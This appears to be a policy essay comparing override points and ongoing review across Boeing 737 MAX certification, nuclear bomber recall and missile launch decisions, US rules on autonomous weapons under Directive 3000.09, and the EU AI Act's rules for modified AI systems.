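### Whether to extend the old design again

Neither the FAA nor the foreign regulators asked whether Boeing should stop extending the 737 and design a new airliner. Under the certification system, the manufacturer chooses the design and the regulator decides whether it is acceptable. The FAA wrote that MCAS could not be removed without a comparable replacement and that Boeing had not offered one, so it assessed an improved MCAS rather than an aircraft that did not need the system.

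This division makes sense for commercial questions. Airlines still wanted an efficient aircraft of this size, and the FAA has no special ability to judge whether an entirely new aircraft would be worth the cost. As with reactors, a safety regulator that also made commercial decisions might become less reliable on safety.

The FAA was well placed to judge when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no criteria existed for making that judgment. Parts of the 737's design still dated from the 1960s, including the basic arrangement of its flight computers, and Boeing and the FAA had judged some modern features impractical to add. The panel asked the FAA to work with other regulators to develop criteria for when a manufacturer must redesign the old features or apply for a new type certificate.

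The FAA replied that this was a matter for future policy and would need research and coordination with other countries. It had good reason not to keep one fleet grounded while it rewrote a rule that applies to every manufacturer. The evidence from the crashes also pointed mainly to MCAS, which was new, rather than to parts inherited from 1967. But the crews had faced several misleading alerts at once, and the cockpit alerting system did not fully meet the latest rule. The age of the design may therefore have contributed to the accidents, though MCAS was the larger cause.

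### The 2020 law and the last two models

In December 2020, a month after the grounding ended, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) explains that the law requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and evaluate more thoroughly how pilots interact with their aircraft. Congress also told the FAA to work with other regulators on reforming the changed-product rule.

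One section nearly forced a decision about the old design. It barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner model after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit alerts met the modern standard. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already approved, but the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 were not. If Boeing missed the deadline, it would have to redesign the alerts or give up the two models.

Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts on every MAX. Days before the deadline, Congress voted to exempt aircraft whose makers had applied for approval before the 2020 law passed, and President Biden signed the exemption on 29 December 2022. In exchange, Congress required an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, first on new MAX aircraft and later on those already in service.

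This improved safety and gave pilots a proper version of what the circuit-breaker proposal had tried to provide. Boeing also had a stronger case for common alerts than in 2012, because airlines now had many MAX aircraft in service and pilots would move between models. But a manufacturer can make the same argument for every later version of an old aircraft, and the argument grows stronger as more of the older models enter service.

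The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. The FAA still approved the MAX 10 by amending an existing type certificate, as it had for the first MAX.

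KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that customers had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s, more than 30% of Boeing's undelivered MAX orders. The company expected to deliver the first of them in 2027, nearly ten years after it introduced the model to compete with Airbus.

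## Bombers that needed a second order and missiles that cannot be recalled

The FAA took 20 months to decide whether the 737 MAX should fly again, but a US president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching has only minutes to decide whether to launch the country's own. Any check on that decision has to happen at an override point, when somebody can still stop the weapons. In the late 1950s the US Air Force built one into its bomber flights by having crews turn back unless they received a second order, but American nuclear missiles have none after launch.

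### How positive control worked

In 1958 the Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command aimed to keep a third of its aircraft loaded and ready to take off immediately, according to a history from Air Force Global Strike Command. But warnings could be false, and Strategic Air Command had no authority to launch these aircraft on its own.

The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces the top-secret paper in which the head of the Air Force explained his solution, first called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". It worked in four steps:

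1. On warning of an attack, the bombers took off and headed for their targets.
2. Each crew flew to a point on the route that planners had chosen before take-off.
3. If a coded order to continue had arrived, the crew checked it and flew on.
4. If no order had arrived, the crew turned round and went home.

Bombers that received no second order therefore turned back. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* explained that the turning point changed with every mission, and that in a false alarm commanders would almost certainly recall the aircraft long before they reached it. Turning back by default protected against other failures, such as a broken radio or indecision at headquarters.

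The same rule governed bombers already in the air. From September to December 1958, in a trial called Head Start, nuclear-armed B-52s from Maine flew continuously on a route over Canada and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, headquarters sent the crews frequent test messages that needed no answer. Only a message marked "no test" would have committed them to combat.

In trials of the procedure, the order to continue reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about five bombers in every hundred would have turned back by mistake. The chief of staff accepted this and expected better radios to bring the figure close to 100%. He also claimed that a launch on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". That was too optimistic, because bombers carrying nuclear weapons can crash, and an enemy who saw them take off might think that an attack had begun. Still, the procedure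 let commanders act on a doubtful warning without starting a war. In the same memo, he wrote that the country would not want to respond to such a warning with missiles "which could not be turned back".

### Why a missile cannot be called back

A land-based missile's engines burn for about five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for another 20 to 25 minutes on a path that depends only on gravity and the speed it has already reached. It cannot fly home like a bomber, so recalling a missile means destroying or disarming it in flight.

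Engineers know how to destroy a missile after launch. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer on the ground can set off by radio if the missile strays. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) mentions a test of the Trident II, a submarine missile, in which the officer came within seconds of setting them off. The armed versions have no such device. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Allen and Levin (2024), a retired Marine general and a technology executive, write that the designers deliberately cut these weapons off from all radio contact.

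This is hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make "every effort" to destroy any weapon of their own that was launched by accident, or to make it harmless. Frankel, a physicist, searched archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this with a missile in flight.

### From detection to impact

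Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, worked out how an American response to a Russian missile attack would unfold.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call in any advisers they can reach |
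| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and decides |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and a personal code, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their weapons |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
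| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 50–60 | American missiles hit Russia |
| 480–720 (8–12 hours) | Bombers based in the United States begin their attacks |

Blair estimates that the president would have about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in half the time.

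The president does not have to launch during those minutes. The silo missiles stay in place unless he orders a launch, and the submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later. In a letter published by the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow argues that launching under attack is one option among many, and that its value is in deterring an attack. The Reagan administration took a similar position. Its policy, according to the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do.

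In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) worries less about the written policy than about the pressure on the president. He expects that Strategic Command would push hard for a launch before the silos were hit if it believed the attack was real. A president could resist, but would have to do so within minutes and against the advice of the people who knew most about the warning.

### The argument over a recall signal

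A recall signal would give the president time to find out whether the warning was true. In Blair's timeline, the first Russian warheads explode by minute 30, when the American missiles are still at least 20 minutes from their targets. If nothing had exploded by then, the president could destroy the missiles in flight.

Strategic Air Command refused to fit such a device because the Soviets might learn how to use it. General Thomas Power, who led the command, warned that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. An enemy that believed it could disarm American missiles might also be less afraid to attack.

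Frankel replied that an enemy would find it almost impossible to guess the signal. Each missile would respond only to its own random number, 32 binary digits long, and would accept only a few attempts. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes of that length, so even 100 attempts would have only about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. If an enemy made 100 attempts on each of the 400 or so American land-based missiles, the chance of disabling even one would be about 1 in 107,000.

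These odds are far better than the 5% failure rate the Air Force accepted for its bombers. But missed radio messages would have turned back only a few bombers, while a spy who stole the codes might disable a large part of the missile force at once. Frankel therefore proposed changing the codes regularly and dividing them among several centres. He also wanted a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once the president had irreversibly decided to attack.

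The second code works well for a deliberate attack, but it does not help in a launch on warning. The president would then need to keep the recall available until the facts were clear, and until then the missiles' security would still depend on keeping the codes secret. Allen and Levin think that modern encryption makes this acceptable. They propose a one-way link, with codes set just before launch, for the Sentinel missile, which is due to replace the Minuteman III. The security objection is weaker than it was in Power's day, but a code could still be stolen.

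The other side's reaction is a harder problem. Russian radars would detect the American missiles, and Russian leaders might fire back before the United States destroyed the missiles. Frankel accepted that quietly disarming the warheads would not reassure anyone. He suggested telling the target country each missile's position and path, and perhaps setting off the warhead in space at very low power so that satellites could detect the X-rays and confirm its destruction. This might work for one stray missile, but after a mistaken launch of several hundred, Russian leaders would have to trust an American promise while the warheads were still on their way.

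A president with a recall signal might also be quicker to launch. Frankel doubted that a president would "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but he also argued that a recall signal would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. It could do so only by making a president more willing to carry out the threat. The case for a recall signal is therefore much stronger for an accidental or unauthorised launch than for a full attack ordered on a false alarm.

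### What Stanislav Petrov decided

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported an American missile, then four more. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov's job was to alert his superiors.

Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed these five. He told his superiors the alarm was false. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

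In *Did Stanislav Petrov Save the World* (2022), Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, disputes Allen and Levin's claim that Petrov "literally saved the world". The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it before anyone acted. The Soviet Union also planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Even if every centre had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. Podvig holds that no missile would have left its silo until warheads had exploded on Soviet soil.

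He admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, but his account is more convincing than the popular one, which assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, as the United States could. He also gives Petrov full credit for courage, because the satellites' designers were proud that computers made the assessment, and Petrov had to contradict the computers.

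Petrov had to decide whether the warning was true. He had no authority to launch missiles or forbid a launch, and nobody had asked him whether the Soviet Union should answer an attack by killing millions of Americans. If the five missiles had been real, his duty would have been to report them.

### Facts, authority and purpose

A person at an override point can check three different things, and in the American system different people are responsible for each.

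| What they check | The question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is the attack real? | Warning teams |
| Authority | Did the order come from the president? | Pentagon staff and weapon crews |
| Purpose | Would this attack achieve anything that justifies it? | The president |

The checks on authority are strict. The president has to prove his identity with a code, and the crews use their own codes to confirm that the order is genuine. But a genuine order can still be a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that reformers now worry mainly about an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorised one.

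The power Truman claimed in August 1945 still belongs to the president alone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. Officers must obey a lawful order even if they think it unwise. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was built for "speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

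The president's question is difficult even when the facts are certain. Nuclear missiles exist mainly to deter an attack, and if an attack is under way, they have already failed. The president would have to judge whether launching them could still achieve something, such as preventing further attacks, and whether that was worth the deaths the launch would cause.

Seven minutes is hardly enough time for a president to judge whether launching an attack makes sense, especially when he spends most of it hearing whether the incoming attack is real. Under positive control, he could send bombers up, wait for better information, and then consider whether an attack still made sense. If he could not decide, the bombers came home. The crews checked only whether an order was genuine, but their long flight gave their superiors time to consider whether the attack should go ahead.

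With missiles, the president never has both time to think and a way to stop the attack. They stay in their silos unless he orders a launch, but he has only a few minutes to decide. Once launched, they fly for half an hour and nobody can recall them. A president can get more time without new equipment by waiting to see whether warheads explode, as the Soviets planned to, but many of the silo missiles might be lost. Some analysts still want the United States to give up prompt launch altogether, while others consider it too useful as a deterrent.

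### What the United States and China have agreed

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made a similar point.

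The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the systems that detect an attack, estimate how certain it is or prepare the president's options. It also leaves "human control" undefined, so a president who approved a computer's recommendation after two minutes would arguably comply. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement a valuable first step.

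American law goes slightly further. ETO AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Section 1638* summarises a US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or interfere with checks that an order is genuine. People must still take "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. These rules protect the checks on authority but do not require a person to check the facts.

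Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, for which the Pentagon already has its own rules on autonomous weapons. It is also looser, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

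According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions or nuclear weapons. The 2024 sentence is therefore still the two governments' firmest joint commitment on this subject.

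AI is moving into the work that Petrov did. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude, though human operators still interpret the warnings.

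Such software could make false alarms rarer. A program that compared satellite images with the heat patterns of known missiles, or looked for faulty sensors, might have caught the 1983 error before Petrov saw it. But Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and Agahi doubts that AI systems will understand the political and military background to a warning well enough to judge it. If operators routinely accepted the software's assessment, the president would still decide whether to launch, as the 2024 statement requires, but nobody would have independently checked the facts behind that decision.

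## US reviews of autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Some weapons can pick and attack a target without anyone approving that attack. Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to review many of these weapons before full development and again before troops use them. After that, the officials review a weapon again only if somebody substantially changes it or wants to use it in a way its approval does not cover. The approval has no expiry date, unlike a private dam's licence.

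### Which weapons need senior approval

The January 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous because it chooses the individual tanks itself.

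Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless their intended use falls under an exemption. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions;
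- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approval process for military purchases, as well as testing and legal review.

Even military leaders have misunderstood these rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that he was wrong. The directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not define "appropriate".

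### What the reviewers check

Three officials must approve a weapon before development, and three must approve it before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

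| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls and training allow for it |
| Performance | The weapon is designed to attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask its operator | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and limits the harm | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
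| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

These checks cover control, safety and law, but not whether the military needs the weapon, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assesses separately. A weapon could therefore pass both reviews even if the threat it was designed to counter was disappearing.

The original edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same two stages. It was closer to a permit system than a ban, because three senior officials could approve a fully autonomous weapon that used lethal force, with no waiver needed. Human Rights Watch (2013), however, read it as a temporary ban on lethal force by such weapons, with a possible waiver. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision added a flowchart and a working group to support the reviewers but no major new limits.

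Both the 2012 and 2023 editions of DoD Directive 3000.09 allow the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 edition leaves out that exception, but it still requires a legal review in a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover.

Outsiders can't tell how often officials use the process. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In January 2023 a defence official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. The lack of known reviews could mean that the military had built few weapons that needed approval, or that it had kept the reviews secret.

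### When a weapon must go back

Under the 2023 edition, a modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Officials have to compare the modified weapon with the version they approved, not just the previous version. Suppose a weapon mistakes 1% of friendly drones for hostile ones, and each of ten software updates raises that rate by a tenth. No single update looks important, but together they raise the rate to about 2.6%. The directive is better designed on this point than the process for the 737 MAX, in which the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that many small changes did not have to be considered together.

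Smaller changes lead to testing rather than senior review. Engineers must check that an update has not weakened critical safety features, and look for new behavior in the weapon. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. An unchanged weapon can therefore be tested again, but only to confirm that it still avoids unintended attacks.

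The directive does not require officials to reconsider an unchanged weapon after a set number of years or to ask whether it is still needed. The 2012 edition set a time limit on the directive itself, but not on the weapons officials approved under it. Officials had to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years, or it would expire in November 2022.

### Legal review and changing software

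Many countries review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. A state that has joined the treaty must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers typically examine whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

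The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The 2012 edition required legal reviews of these weapons, and the 2023 edition specifies that the reviews cover their "acquisition, procurement, or modification".

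The word "modification" matters because software can change what a weapon attacks without changing its appearance. A lawyer who approves an artillery shell can expect later shells to behave in much the same way, but one who approves target-recognition software knows only how that version behaved in tests. An update may make the software worse at telling an ambulance from an army truck.

The directive also requires officials to confirm, before fielding an autonomous weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. This is a sensible safety measure, but it makes frequent changes more likely. If engineers released an update every two weeks and each legal review took ten days, lawyers would be reviewing a version on about 260 days of the year.

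Lawyers could avoid a new review of every update by approving a range of behaviour in advance, such as a maximum error rate and a fixed list of target types. An update would need a new legal review only if tests showed that it took the weapon's behaviour outside that range. This would work fairly well for planned updates, but less well when an enemy's new camouflage makes unchanged software less accurate. The directive does not specify how large a change must be to count as a modification for legal purposes.

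### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. In a chapter on the future, military planners expect a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They write that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

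Having AI start attacks while a person monitors them would reverse the default. An attack that a person has to start doesn't happen if nobody acts, but one that AI starts goes ahead unless the person monitoring it notices a problem in time. The Air Force chose the opposite default for its bombers in the 1950s, when crews turned back unless they received a second order.

The doctrine describes a possible future and does not approve any particular weapon. It warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for attacks. Its drafters called for unambiguous ethical guidelines but did not supply them. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

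### The June order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review of the directive to keep up with advances in AI. The memorandum's stated aims are to speed up the military's adoption of AI while keeping the systems reliable and controllable. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

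The 2012 edition of the directive already had a five-year deadline, although CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The annual review is much more frequent, but it covers the policy, not each weapon, so officials could rewrite the rules every year without re-examining anything they had already fielded.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. It does not seem to have announced a new edition by early December. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon had approved the targeting doctrine without telling the public.

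People who wanted changes disagreed about what to change. The CSIS analysts argued that the directive should cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones that carry out the attacks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more limited update to the definitions. The CSIS proposal would close a gap, since the directive applies only to weapons and officials could decide that targeting software is not a weapon.

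Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision under President Biden, was less worried. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons regardless of the new text, and thought Congress should write the human role into law. Congress was already considering this. In June, a Senate committee voted to put the directive's review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version left more to the Pentagon.

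### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons that stop drones. According to a Pentagon announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

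ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials must use other agencies' earlier approvals and test results to speed up their own decisions. Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, but the person who made it must tell Hegseth's office.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it changed which lawyers receive completed reviews and removed a line about coordinating a review before fielding. It also told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction".

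The rule against repeat safety reviews is reasonable, because testing the same weapon again for the same job would seldom reveal anything new. The word "material" is its weak point, because officials who compare each update only with the one before it could miss a gradual decline like the one in the ten-update example.

The memorandum also allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. These can expire, so a policy meant to speed up approvals could give some weapons an end date, which Directive 3000.09 does not. But temporary approvals are meant to last only while officials finish the paperwork for a longer one, and they could expire without anyone asking whether the weapon is still needed.

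### How fast the Pentagon should approve weapons

Supporters of faster approval point to Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Unauthorised drones have also flown over American bases. If officials repeating one another's work keep a tested interceptor in a warehouse, soldiers are exposed to attacks it could have stopped. Hegseth argued on 30 September that war was changing "faster than the process to support it". The same day he ordered the Pentagon to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review.

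The CSIS analysts add that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones and learning from each attack. They want American forces to gain similar experience in exercises, where mistakes do less harm. This is a better argument for more testing than for less review, since exercises would produce the evidence that reviewers need.

Critics worry that speed will remove people from decisions to kill. After American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school in Iran, Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of those decisions would make it easier to go to war. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to the report carried by NDTV. Outdated data had reportedly labelled the school as a military facility. Better AI might have helped, since targeting experts hope software can check old target data against public maps. But a faster process leaves less time for someone to notice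 that a building's use has changed.

Critics also doubt that the Pentagon can monitor what it approves. In October 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February.

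The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. But its findings weaken the case for quick approval, which depends on someone noticing later when conditions change. Liang reports that the Pentagon also proposed a two-thirds budget cut for its operational testing office, which decides much of the retesting of autonomous weapons after a change.

### An interceptor that becomes an attack weapon

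Suppose the Army buys a small interceptor drone to defend a base in a war zone. It finds incoming drones and rams them, while an operator watches and can call it off. The interceptor needs no senior review, because it is a supervised weapon that attacks equipment to defend a staffed base. Two years later, a commander wants to use it against enemy supply trucks 20 miles away.

| What the commander wants | What the 2023 directive requires | Senior approval needed? |
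|---|---|---|
| The unmodified interceptor finds and attacks trucks by itself | Commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval | Yes |
| Engineers add software that recognises trucks, and the interceptor attacks them by itself | The same approval, plus retesting and a legal review of the modification | Yes |
| An operator selects each truck before launch | The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode, and the interceptor has one | Probably |
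| The interceptor attacks drones on the ground that are about to take off for the base | The exemption covers "local defense", which the directive does not define | Unclear |

The most important rule here bars commanders from using a weapon outside the exemptions. It applies even to an unaltered interceptor, so a change of use alone requires approval. The counter-drone memorandum leaves this rule in place, because it bars repeat safety reviews only for the same use, and attacking trucks is a different use.

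The legal rules are less clear when only the use changes. The directive requires a legal review when the Army buys or modifies the interceptor, but not when a commander uses it for a new purpose. Lawyers would still review the new use if the commander sought senior approval, and the law of war applies to every attack. A country bound by Article 36 might also have to treat the new use as a new "method of warfare".

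In practice, the commander has to recognise that the new mission falls outside the exemption and report it, but he might sincerely believe that destroying trucks full of drones counts as defending the base. The directive also requires less monitoring of exempt weapons. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must confirm that somebody will watch for changes in how troops use it. For an exempt weapon, the Army has to watch only for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. The directive does make combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in each region, responsible for keeping weapons within the exemptions, but this gives the duty to catch the change to the same chain of command that wants to use the interceptor against trucks.

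If the fighting moves away from a base and few hostile drones approach, a larger share of the interceptor's attacks will hit harmless drones. The directive does not require senior officials to review the interceptor again, because neither it nor its use has changed. The Army might notice the change in conditions and order more tests, but these would not show whether the base still needed the interceptor.

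## AI systems already in use: who can reopen what they are for

Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the European Union's rules on civilian AI generally require a new review only after a substantial change. US government agencies must monitor their riskiest AI systems and stop using those that fail. Neither the European nor the American rules require an outsider to ask at regular intervals whether an unchanged system is still worth having. They also don't settle who decides what a model is for once its maker has supplied it, which is the question behind a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

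### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider (the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.

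The assessment takes the system's intended purpose as given. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Apart from banning some practices, such as social scoring, the Act lets providers decide which purposes are worth pursuing.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under the Commission's *Recital 128*, a system with a new purpose counts as a new system. Systems that keep learning in use do not need a new assessment for changes their providers planned in advance.

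*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows how hard this rule is to apply. In its example, a retailer buys a tool that has been assessed and approved for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The first five rows of the table come from CERRE, and the last follows from the legal definition.

| What happens to the hiring tool | New assessment? |
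|---|---|
| The retailer also judges its own staff for promotion with it, using attendance records and a new video feature | Likely |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's own settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the AI model inside it with a newer one | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |
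| Nothing changes except that the retailer no longer needs the tool | No |

CERRE points out that providers can reduce the number of changes that will need a new assessment later by describing more of them in the first assessment.

An unchanged system can also get worse because of what happens around it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward alarm made by a different company uses that estimate to set its sensitivity. If the first company makes a planned update to its system, the alarm may become less accurate even though it has not changed. It is unclear whether either company would need a new assessment.

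According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the assessor can extend it only after a reassessment. But for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and needs no such certificate. Even when a certificate expires, the assessor only checks again whether the system meets the requirements, so no one ever has to justify the purpose of an unchanged system again.

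### Old systems and a new ban

Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. They did so partly because technical standards were lacking. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

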